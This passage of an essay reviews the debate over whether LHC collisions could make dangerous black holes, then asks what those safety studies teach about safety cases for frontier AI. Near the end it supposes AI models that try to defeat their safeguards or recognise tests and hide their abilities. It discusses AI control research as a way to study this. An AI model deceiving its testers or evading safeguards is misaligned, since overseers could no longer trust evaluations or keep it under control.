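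The hole would turn about 17,000 tonnes of the Earth into radiation every year. Its power would be about 1,300 times the heat flowing out of the Earth's interior and about a third of what the Earth receives from the Sun. Plaga expected catastrophic heating and earthquakes. Near the surface, the hole would release as much energy every second as a 12-megaton bomb, so he also considered a disaster confined to CERN and its surroundings.

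Inside a white dwarf, the same hole would emit about 6 × 10^19 watts, roughly a ten-thousandth of what the star already gives off as it cools. The hole would take more than 10^10 times the star's present age to consume it, so the existence of old white dwarfs is not evidence against such a hole.

White dwarfs might still provide a test. Each would trap more than 5,000 holes every 10 million years, so the holes' combined output would match the star's own cooling in less than 20 million years, and old white dwarfs could not have become as faint as they are. Giddings and Mangano had already used this effect on cooling to argue against holes whose growth is limited by radiation. Plaga replied in a footnote that the holes would tend to merge, which might keep their number small, and left the question for further study.

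### A tenth of a microwatt

Giddings and Mangano (2008) answered Plaga the same month in *Comments on Claimed Risk from Metastable Black Holes*. In Hawking's theory, the power of the radiation depends on the radius of the horizon. For a radius of 10^-7 metres, they calculated about 0.1 microwatts, some 10^23 times less than Plaga's figure. (Including their formula's factor for one extra dimension gives a result closer to 1 microwatt, which does not affect the argument.) Plaga's scenario supposes that the radiation is weaker than Hawking's theory predicts, so its power cannot exceed the Hawking value.

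They traced the discrepancy to his use of a formula for ordinary black holes. An ordinary black hole with a mass of 1 kilogram would have a radius of about 10^-27 metres and be extremely hot. Plaga's hole is 10^20 times wider, and by Hawking's formula its surface would have a temperature of about 3,600 kelvin. To emit 10^16 watts, it would need a temperature of more than a billion kelvin.

Plaga answered that the reply assumed the theory in dispute. He said he had used Hawking's formula only to fix the radiation's strength at the mass M_N, and had followed Casadio and Harms for everything below that mass. That description is fair, but he then has to explain why a hole would radiate over twenty orders of magnitude less than Hawking's theory predicts when it is small, and about twenty orders of magnitude more than the theory predicts when it weighs a kilogram.

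The microcanonical approach does not provide that explanation. It should differ from the usual calculation when a single emitted particle carries away much of the hole's mass, but not for a 1-kilogram hole emitting photons. Giddings and Mangano called a serious difference at that mass implausible, though they left a fuller explanation for later.

They also argued that their white-dwarf bounds would still apply, because radiation at or below Hawking's rate could not hold back the infalling matter. Plaga objected that their calculation had left out Hawking radiation. He was right, but few versions of his scenario remain possible, because a hole that radiates weakly consumes the white dwarf, and one that radiates strongly enough to save the star exceeds Hawking's rate enormously.

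### Casadio, Fabi and Harms

In January 2009 Casadio, Fabi and Harms (2009), two of whom were among the model's originators, published *Possibility of Catastrophic Black Hole Growth in the Warped Brane-World Scenario*. They calculated how the mass and momentum of such a hole change as it moves through the Earth. They found that some holes only shrink, while others grow at first and then evaporate, because their radiation increases with mass faster than their intake does. None reaches the stage at which matter flows in like a fluid.

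That result depends on a critical mass M_c, which Plaga calls M_N. A hole's lifetime is proportional to the cube of M_c. Plaga calculated that a hole needs about 0.6 milliseconds to reach the size of an atom, after which runaway growth begins. He also calculated that it survives that long only if M_c is above about 13,000 kilograms. According to Plaga, Casadio and colleagues had called values above 10^4 kilograms physically unreasonable.

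M_c follows from the length scale of the extra dimension, which laboratory tests of gravity at the time limited to 44 micrometres. Casadio and colleagues used 1 micrometre as an example, which gives about 100 kilograms. Plaga objected that they then treated that figure as an upper limit. A later version of their paper states a limit of 10^3 kilograms for 44 micrometres, but its formula gives nearly 10^5 kilograms.

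Plaga was right on this point, and by his figures any length between about 15 and 44 micrometres allows runaway growth. In 2020 physicists at the University of Washington lowered the limit on the size of an extra dimension to 30 micrometres, which still leaves lengths between about 15 and 30 micrometres possible. Casadio, Fabi and colleagues (2009), in *Theoretical survey of tidal-charged black holes at the LHC*, examined a wider range of parameters and again found no hole that reached the dangerous stage.

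The model has a more basic weakness. Casadio, Fabi and Harms, like Plaga, set the strength of the radiation by matching it to that of an ordinary black hole at M_c. In their example, a hole of that mass has a radius of 10^-6 metres by the extra-dimensional formula and 10^-25 metres by the ordinary one. They acknowledge that this jump of 19 orders of magnitude probably means the description fails there. They consider it harmless because their holes never come near M_c, but the matching at M_c determines how slowly even the smallest holes decay. Giddings and Mangano had found essentially the same mismatch in Plaga's calculation.

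Plaga placed his scenario in a model by Lisa Randall and Raman Sundrum, in which a single warped dimension extends without limit. In that model, the length scale of the warping and the fundamental mass together determine the strength of ordinary gravity. If the length is 44 micrometres or less, the fundamental mass must be at least several hundred thousand TeV, and the LHC could not make black holes. Neither side in the exchange raised this difficulty. Plaga set the mass to 1 TeV, and Casadio and colleagues treated the two relevant lengths as independent. Giddings and Mangano describe a different warped model that does allow 1 TeV, but they call it finely tuned.

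Plaga's scenario is therefore very unlikely, but mainly for theoretical reasons. The survival of white dwarfs does not rule it out unless someone shows that the trapped holes would not merge. The astronomical argument was meant to show that the Earth is safe even if the theory of black-hole radiation is wrong, and it does so for holes that do not radiate. For Plaga's holes, the case for safety still depends on that theory being at least roughly right.

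Plaga had a second objection, which the reply did not address. Giddings and Mangano assume that a black hole has at least three times the fundamental mass, because their description of it is unreliable below that. Lighter holes might still form, and might interact less with matter than the formulas predict. Plaga noted that with two extra dimensions, a less than tenfold reduction in this interaction could let the critical holes escape from white dwarfs. For the heaviest holes, a factor of two to six would be enough, depending on the star. This is a gap in the safety argument, although nobody has proposed a mechanism that would weaken the interaction this much. Plaga recommended raising the collider's energy by a factor of about two at a time and checking for signs of long-lived holes before each increase.

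### Searches at the collider

The LHC began colliding protons at 7 TeV in 2010. CMS, one of its two largest experiments, looked for events in which many energetic particles fly out at once, as they would from an evaporating black hole. It found no more of these events than expected from ordinary collisions and excluded black holes with minimum masses below 3.5 to 4.5 TeV, depending on the model. In 2018 CMS published a search of collisions at 13 TeV that raised the limit to as much as 10.1 TeV. The other large experiment, ATLAS, later searched for black holes that decay into just two particles, a lepton (such as an electron) and a quark. It excluded those with masses below 9.2 TeV in a model with six extra dimensions.

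All these searches look for black holes that decay inside the detector, the kind that Koch and colleagues put in branch D0. A stable, neutral hole would leave the detector unseen, and its only sign would be an imbalance in the momentum of the other particles, if any recoiled against it. Failing to find evaporating holes therefore gives no information about whether a stable one would be harmless.

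Another kind of search does not depend on how black holes decay. If extra dimensions exist, some collisions should produce gravitons, the particles thought to carry gravity, which would escape into those dimensions and leave a single jet of particles with nothing visible to balance its momentum. In 2021 ATLAS reported no excess of such events, which puts the fundamental mass above 11.2 TeV for two extra dimensions and above 5.9 TeV for six. If black holes need at least three times that mass, the LHC's collisions, which have never exceeded 13.6 TeV, have too little energy to make them. The limits do not cover warped models like Plaga's, or the lighter holes in his second objection.

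The Earth's survival since 2010 is only weak evidence that the LHC does not make dangerous black holes. In Giddings and Mangano's fastest case without warping, a hole's growth takes tens of thousands of years, so its effects would not be noticeable yet. Plaga's hole would have reached full power within milliseconds of coming to rest, and nobody has seen anything like it. But even if the LHC made such holes, the Earth might trap only about one during the collider's working life.

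## What the collider record offers AI safety cases

A reader can accept all the physics in the LHC safety studies and still wonder how likely such studies are to contain a mistake. Even a small chance of one might matter, because the whole planet is at stake. Researchers at Oxford and an American law professor made this argument, and writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have since used the collider disputes in their own arguments.

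### How far to trust a very small probability

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that a calculated risk holds only if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

A safety report gives only P(X | A), the chance of disaster if its argument is sound. Suppose this figure is one in a billion, but the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the chance of disaster if it is flawed is also one in a thousand. Multiplying the last two chances gives one in a million, so the total risk is about a thousand times the reported figure. The total would still be one in a million if the reported figure were zero.

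Ord and colleagues had no error rates for risk assessments, so they borrowed rates from other fields. One analysis of biomedical papers implied that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 would be retracted if every journal's papers were scrutinized as closely as those in leading journals. Hospital staff give the wrong dose about 1 to 2% of the time they administer a drug. Physicists make serious mistakes too. The designers of Castle Bravo, an American bomb test in 1954, predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but it released 15 because they had overlooked the contribution of lithium-7.

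One study of RHIC put the risk from strangelets below 2 × 10^-9 per year, using an argument with about 30 steps. If each step had one chance in 10,000 of being wrong, the argument would have about a 0.3% chance of failing, more than a million times the stated bound. In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the safety case for RHIC. The case counted Earth's survival as evidence that such disasters are rare, but people can live only on a planet that has survived, so they would see a surviving Earth even if disasters were common. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and still found a risk below 10^-12 per year, but by then the collider had run for five years with a flawed safety case.

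For the LHC, Ord and colleagues counted the loss as at least 6.5 billion deaths. If society would accept no more than 1,000 expected deaths, the chance that the safety argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance of disaster if it is, must be below 1.5 × 10^-7. Even if the chance of a serious flaw were only one in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They saw no justification for a figure that low. They concluded that the existing safety report should not be the final word, and that an interdisciplinary group should work on the missing estimates.

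The 0.15% seems easier to reach than Ord and colleagues suggest. Even if a safety paper is flawed, black holes would be dangerous only if space had extra dimensions of a suitable size and the collider made holes that neither evaporate nor stay charged, and that grow quickly. Koch and colleagues' paper contains a faulty inequality and probably a miscounted number of dimensions, but neither makes a disaster noticeably more likely. General error rates therefore overstate the chance of an error that matters here. This is a judgement, though, and Ord and colleagues were right that nobody had put a defensible number on it.

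They also applied their reasoning to their own argument, concluding that a reader who thinks it has a 90% chance of being wrong should still raise a reported risk of one in a billion to about one in ten million.

### When a second argument helps

A second argument lowers the risk of error if it would fail for different reasons than the first. Two independent arguments, each with a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, have a one in a million chance of both being flawed. But if both rest on an assumption that has a one in 10,000 chance of being false, the chance that both fail is at least one in 10,000, and adding more arguments that rest on the same assumption cannot reduce the risk below that level.

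Ord and colleagues praised Giddings and Mangano for combining arguments from evaporation, charge and dense stars, each needed only if the earlier ones fail. Evaporation and loss of charge both involve quantum effects near the black hole, while the survival of old stars is a different kind of evidence.

The arguments are not fully separate, however. In Plaga's scenario, a single departure from Hawking's theory would defeat both the argument from evaporation and the argument from the stars' survival. Some shared errors do not weaken the safety case. If holes grew ten times faster than Giddings and Mangano calculated, they would consume both the Earth and white dwarfs sooner, so the survival of white dwarfs would still be evidence against such holes.

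### Experts with a stake

Johnson (2009), in *The Black Hole Case*, considered what a court should do if a lawsuit against the LHC got past the question of jurisdiction. The judge would depend on expert witnesses, each with a personal stake, either a career in physics or a fear of being killed by a black hole. In a later chapter, *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, Johnson (2017) reported that all five members of LSAG came from CERN's theory division. Giddings was not on CERN's staff when he worked on the long safety paper, but CERN had already approved a visiting position for him. Johnson also noted that the rate at which a stable black hole would grow depends on the number of extra dimensions, which the collider was meant to investigate.

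Johnson was also suspicious of how the case for safety had changed. Physicists first said that no foreseeable collider could make black holes. After theorists showed in 2001 that the LHC might, CERN relied on Hawking radiation, and when a prominent physicist questioned that theory in 2004, CERN commissioned new work. Johnson thought this pattern could be a sign that the research aimed at a fixed result, and quoted the CERN theorist John Ellis, who in 2010 called the reviews a "foregone conclusion". The pattern is weak evidence of bias, since honest researchers also revise an argument when someone finds a flaw in it. Giddings and Mangano also kept Hawking radiation as one of several arguments, though Johnson implies that the physicists gave up on it.

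His complaint about wording is stronger. Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever", which allows for a risk too small to matter. LSAG, relying on their work, wrote that the black holes "present no conceivable danger". CERN's Scientific Policy Committee then described LSAG's report as offering "proof". The claims grew stronger at each step, although the evidence was the same. Koch and colleagues instead weakened their wording, changing "proofs" to "arguments".

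Part of this was deliberate. Jos Engelen, CERN's chief scientific officer, told the *New Yorker* in 2007 that officials had been instructed to call the probability zero rather than very small. Mangano did give a number in a talk at Oxford, less than 10^-40. According to Johnson, this was the chance that one particular white dwarf would have survived if the LHC could make dangerous black holes. It is not the chance that the LHC destroys the Earth, and it is only as reliable as the calculation of what such black holes would do to the star.

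Johnson suggests that judges who cannot assess the physics should look at the scientists' loyalties and institutions, and at how complicated their argument is, since a long chain of reasoning leaves more room for bias. On complexity, Koch and colleagues' six-page paper does better than Giddings and Mangano's ninety pages. But a short argument can be wrong too, and reviewers can miss simple things. In 2007 one of the LHC's magnet units broke apart in a test because its designers had overlooked an imbalance of forces that reviewers also missed in four engineering reviews.

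### Who cites the colliders in debates about AI

No paper on AI safety cases appears to cite LSAG or Koch and colleagues. Commentators link the collider studies to AI safety by analogy, and they use that analogy to support opposite conclusions.

AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* compares five episodes, including the first atomic bomb, early genetic engineering and AI. Its collider example is RHIC in 1999, not the LHC. It gives the upper bound on the strangelet risk as 2 × 10^-8 over ten years, which the physicists responsible for the bound called "safe and stringent". In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, written in 2000, the physicist Adrian Kent objected that such a bound allows for 120 expected deaths, and that nobody would permit an experiment certain to kill 120 people. Kent suggested a limit of 10^-15 per year,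 or far lower if future generations count. He wanted experts with no stake in an experiment to help set the limit well in advance.

AI Impacts also points out that the physicists could at least calculate a bound on the risk, while AI researchers have no agreed method for doing so. In a survey it cites, the median AI researcher put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5 to 10%, millions of times the bound that Kent thought too high.

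In a statement to a US Senate forum on AI, Hodan Omaar (2023), an analyst at the technology policy think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, used the LHC to argue against alarm. She compared talk of "God-like AI" with the fear of black holes, and noted that the collider had made no dangerous black hole and that halting the research would have been misguided. She added that the absence of a catastrophe does not make oversight unnecessary, and proposed an institute to watch for signs of human-level AI. Her comparison leaves out the safety studies. The good outcome alone shows little. Physicists' work on what a stable black hole would do gave a better reason for confidence in 2008.

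In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone may ignore it. This could seem to forbid almost anything, since anyone can invent a terrible outcome, but Price answers that much depends on the expertise of the people who raise the alarm. He does not discuss the LHC, but it differs from AI on that test, because nearly all specialists rejected Rössler's physics, whereas leading AI researchers disagree about the danger.

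Some writers on AI look to the atomic bomb instead. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, names only the Trinity test of July 1945 as a precedent for risking everything on the planet. Physicists had calculated that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, but their report called for further work. Häggström likens this to OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, which says that the model probably cannot yet replicate itself and gather resources, but that the question needs more research. He thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a model.

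Twenty years after his work on colliders, Tegmark also drew on the Trinity nuclear test. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), which he co-wrote, defines the "Compton constant" as the probability that humans lose control of an AI far more capable than they are. It is named after the physicist Arthur Compton, who supposedly agreed to the test because the chance of igniting the atmosphere was small enough. The paper calls the story apocryphal and gives the figure as 3 in 100,000. AI Impacts gives 3 in a million, and PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* gives 1 in 3 million. Hans Bethe, who led the bomb project's theoretical division, denied that there had ever been such a probability.

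Tegmark wants AI companies to calculate the constant before they build such systems. PC Gamer reports that his own estimate is 90%. Any such number would depend on the model behind it, as Ord and colleagues warned. A hidden mistake in a collider model can mean that the true risk is a thousand times higher than an estimate of one in a billion, but when the estimate is 90%, the true risk can hardly be much higher and might well be lower.

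### What an AI safety case contains

A safety case sets out the reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965, and aircraft makers, railways and oil platform operators use it too. In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Buhl, Sett and colleagues proposed it for the most capable general-purpose AI systems. The developer would write the case, a third party would review it, and company directors or a regulator would then decide whether to release the system.

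Each safety case would have a scope, an objective, an argument and evidence. In one illustration, Buhl and colleagues set the objective of keeping the chance of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people below 10^-7 per year. If that event killed all eight billion people alive, the limit would still allow 800 expected deaths a year. Koch and colleagues' paper has a scope (collisions at the LHC), an argument and evidence, but its objective is to rule out a black-hole disaster altogether, with no numerical limit.

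Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticised how AI researchers had adopted safety cases. In older industries, engineers begin a safety case during design, use it to find and reduce hazards, and maintain it until the system is retired. Much of the AI work covers only whether a finished model is safe to release, and its evidence is that tests found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues warn that this can lead to "paper safety", documents that merely approve a decision already made. Johnson had a similar suspicion about CERN, whose reviewers also examined a machine already under construction or complete.

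### What carries over

Koch and colleagues' list of branches is the easiest feature to copy. It works because it depends on a few broad properties, such as whether a hole loses energy faster than it gains it. Buhl and colleagues say nobody could assess every possible risk from a general-purpose model one by one. But a developer could still ask whether the model could cause a given harm, whether it would try to, and whether safeguards would stop it. Such a list also shows critics where to direct their objections. Plaga could say which branch his black hole belonged in, and that branch turned out to contain the faulty step.

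Koch and colleagues also assumed, for the sake of argument, that the accepted theory was wrong. Researchers in "AI control" similarly assume that a model may be trying to defeat its safeguards, and look for safeguards that would hold anyway. This would be a strong basis for a safety case, but according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), nobody had yet demonstrated one.

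AI safety cases can also use worst-case values, but the cautious assumption can differ between parts of the argument. Giddings and Mangano, for example, assumed that black holes would grow quickly in the Earth but slowly in stars. An AI developer would likewise have to assume that a model is better at causing harm than it appears in tests, but that an AI system used to monitor it is worse at monitoring. Buhl and colleagues make the first kind of allowance in their example, which adds a margin for a year of improvements in how people use a model and requires a new safety case once improvements exceed that margin.

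Publication and outside review helped at CERN because the evidence was open. Plaga could challenge Giddings and Mangano, and they could answer him, using published formulas and the known properties of stars, without needing CERN's permission. Checking an AI safety case requires the model, details of its training and its safeguards, and the developer controls access to all of these. Buhl and colleagues accept that some cases may not be fully public. CERN's reviewers also had a complete argument to assess, while outside evaluators of AI had no demonstrated safety case based on control as of October 2026. CERN is still an imperfect example because its own advisory committee organised the review. Kent's demand for experts with no stake would also apply to AI companies.

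### What may not carry over

High-energy collisions have happened in nature for billions of years, but there is no comparable natural record of advanced AI systems. Even the LHC's collisions had no exact match in nature, because any black holes made by cosmic rays would be fast, while the collider might make slow ones. *Should We Ban Physics?*, a blog post, argues that a rule allowing only experiments with an exact natural equivalent would have prohibited the LHC and much of physics. Physicists could correct for the difference in speed because they had well-tested theories of how particles lose energy and how stars are built, but AI researchers have no theory of that quality. The British government's AI Security Institute (2024) wrote in *Safety cases at AISI* that nobody could yet build a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of the time.

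The LHC is also a more stable object of study than an AI model. Its magnets limit its energy, and the safety studies covered collisions up to its design energy. Developers keep changing AI models after release, and Häggström notes that users have kept finding new abilities in them for many months.

The most serious difference is that an AI model, unlike a black hole, might recognise that it is being tested and hide what it can do. Häggström concludes that the tests are circular, because they are informative only if the model is already known not to deceive its testers. His conclusion is too strong if other evidence can reveal deception. Buhl and colleagues suggest studying a model's internal workings and its training, though they say developers did not yet understand their models well enough for this.

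Defenders of AI safety cases can reply that regulators in other industries began licensing reactors and airliners without a natural record going back billions of years. In place of such a record, Feakins and colleagues point to the engineering decisions made throughout development, which they say make an aircraft engine safe. Tests are only part of the evidence. The defenders are right that a safety case doesn't need a natural record like the one cosmic rays provide for the collider. But engine designers know how their materials behave under stress, and they can test parts separately. AI developers can document their decisions just as carefully, yet they know much less about how a choice made in training will affect what the model does later. Buhl and colleagues accept the consequence that developers should not deploy the most advanced systems until an adequate safety case is possible.
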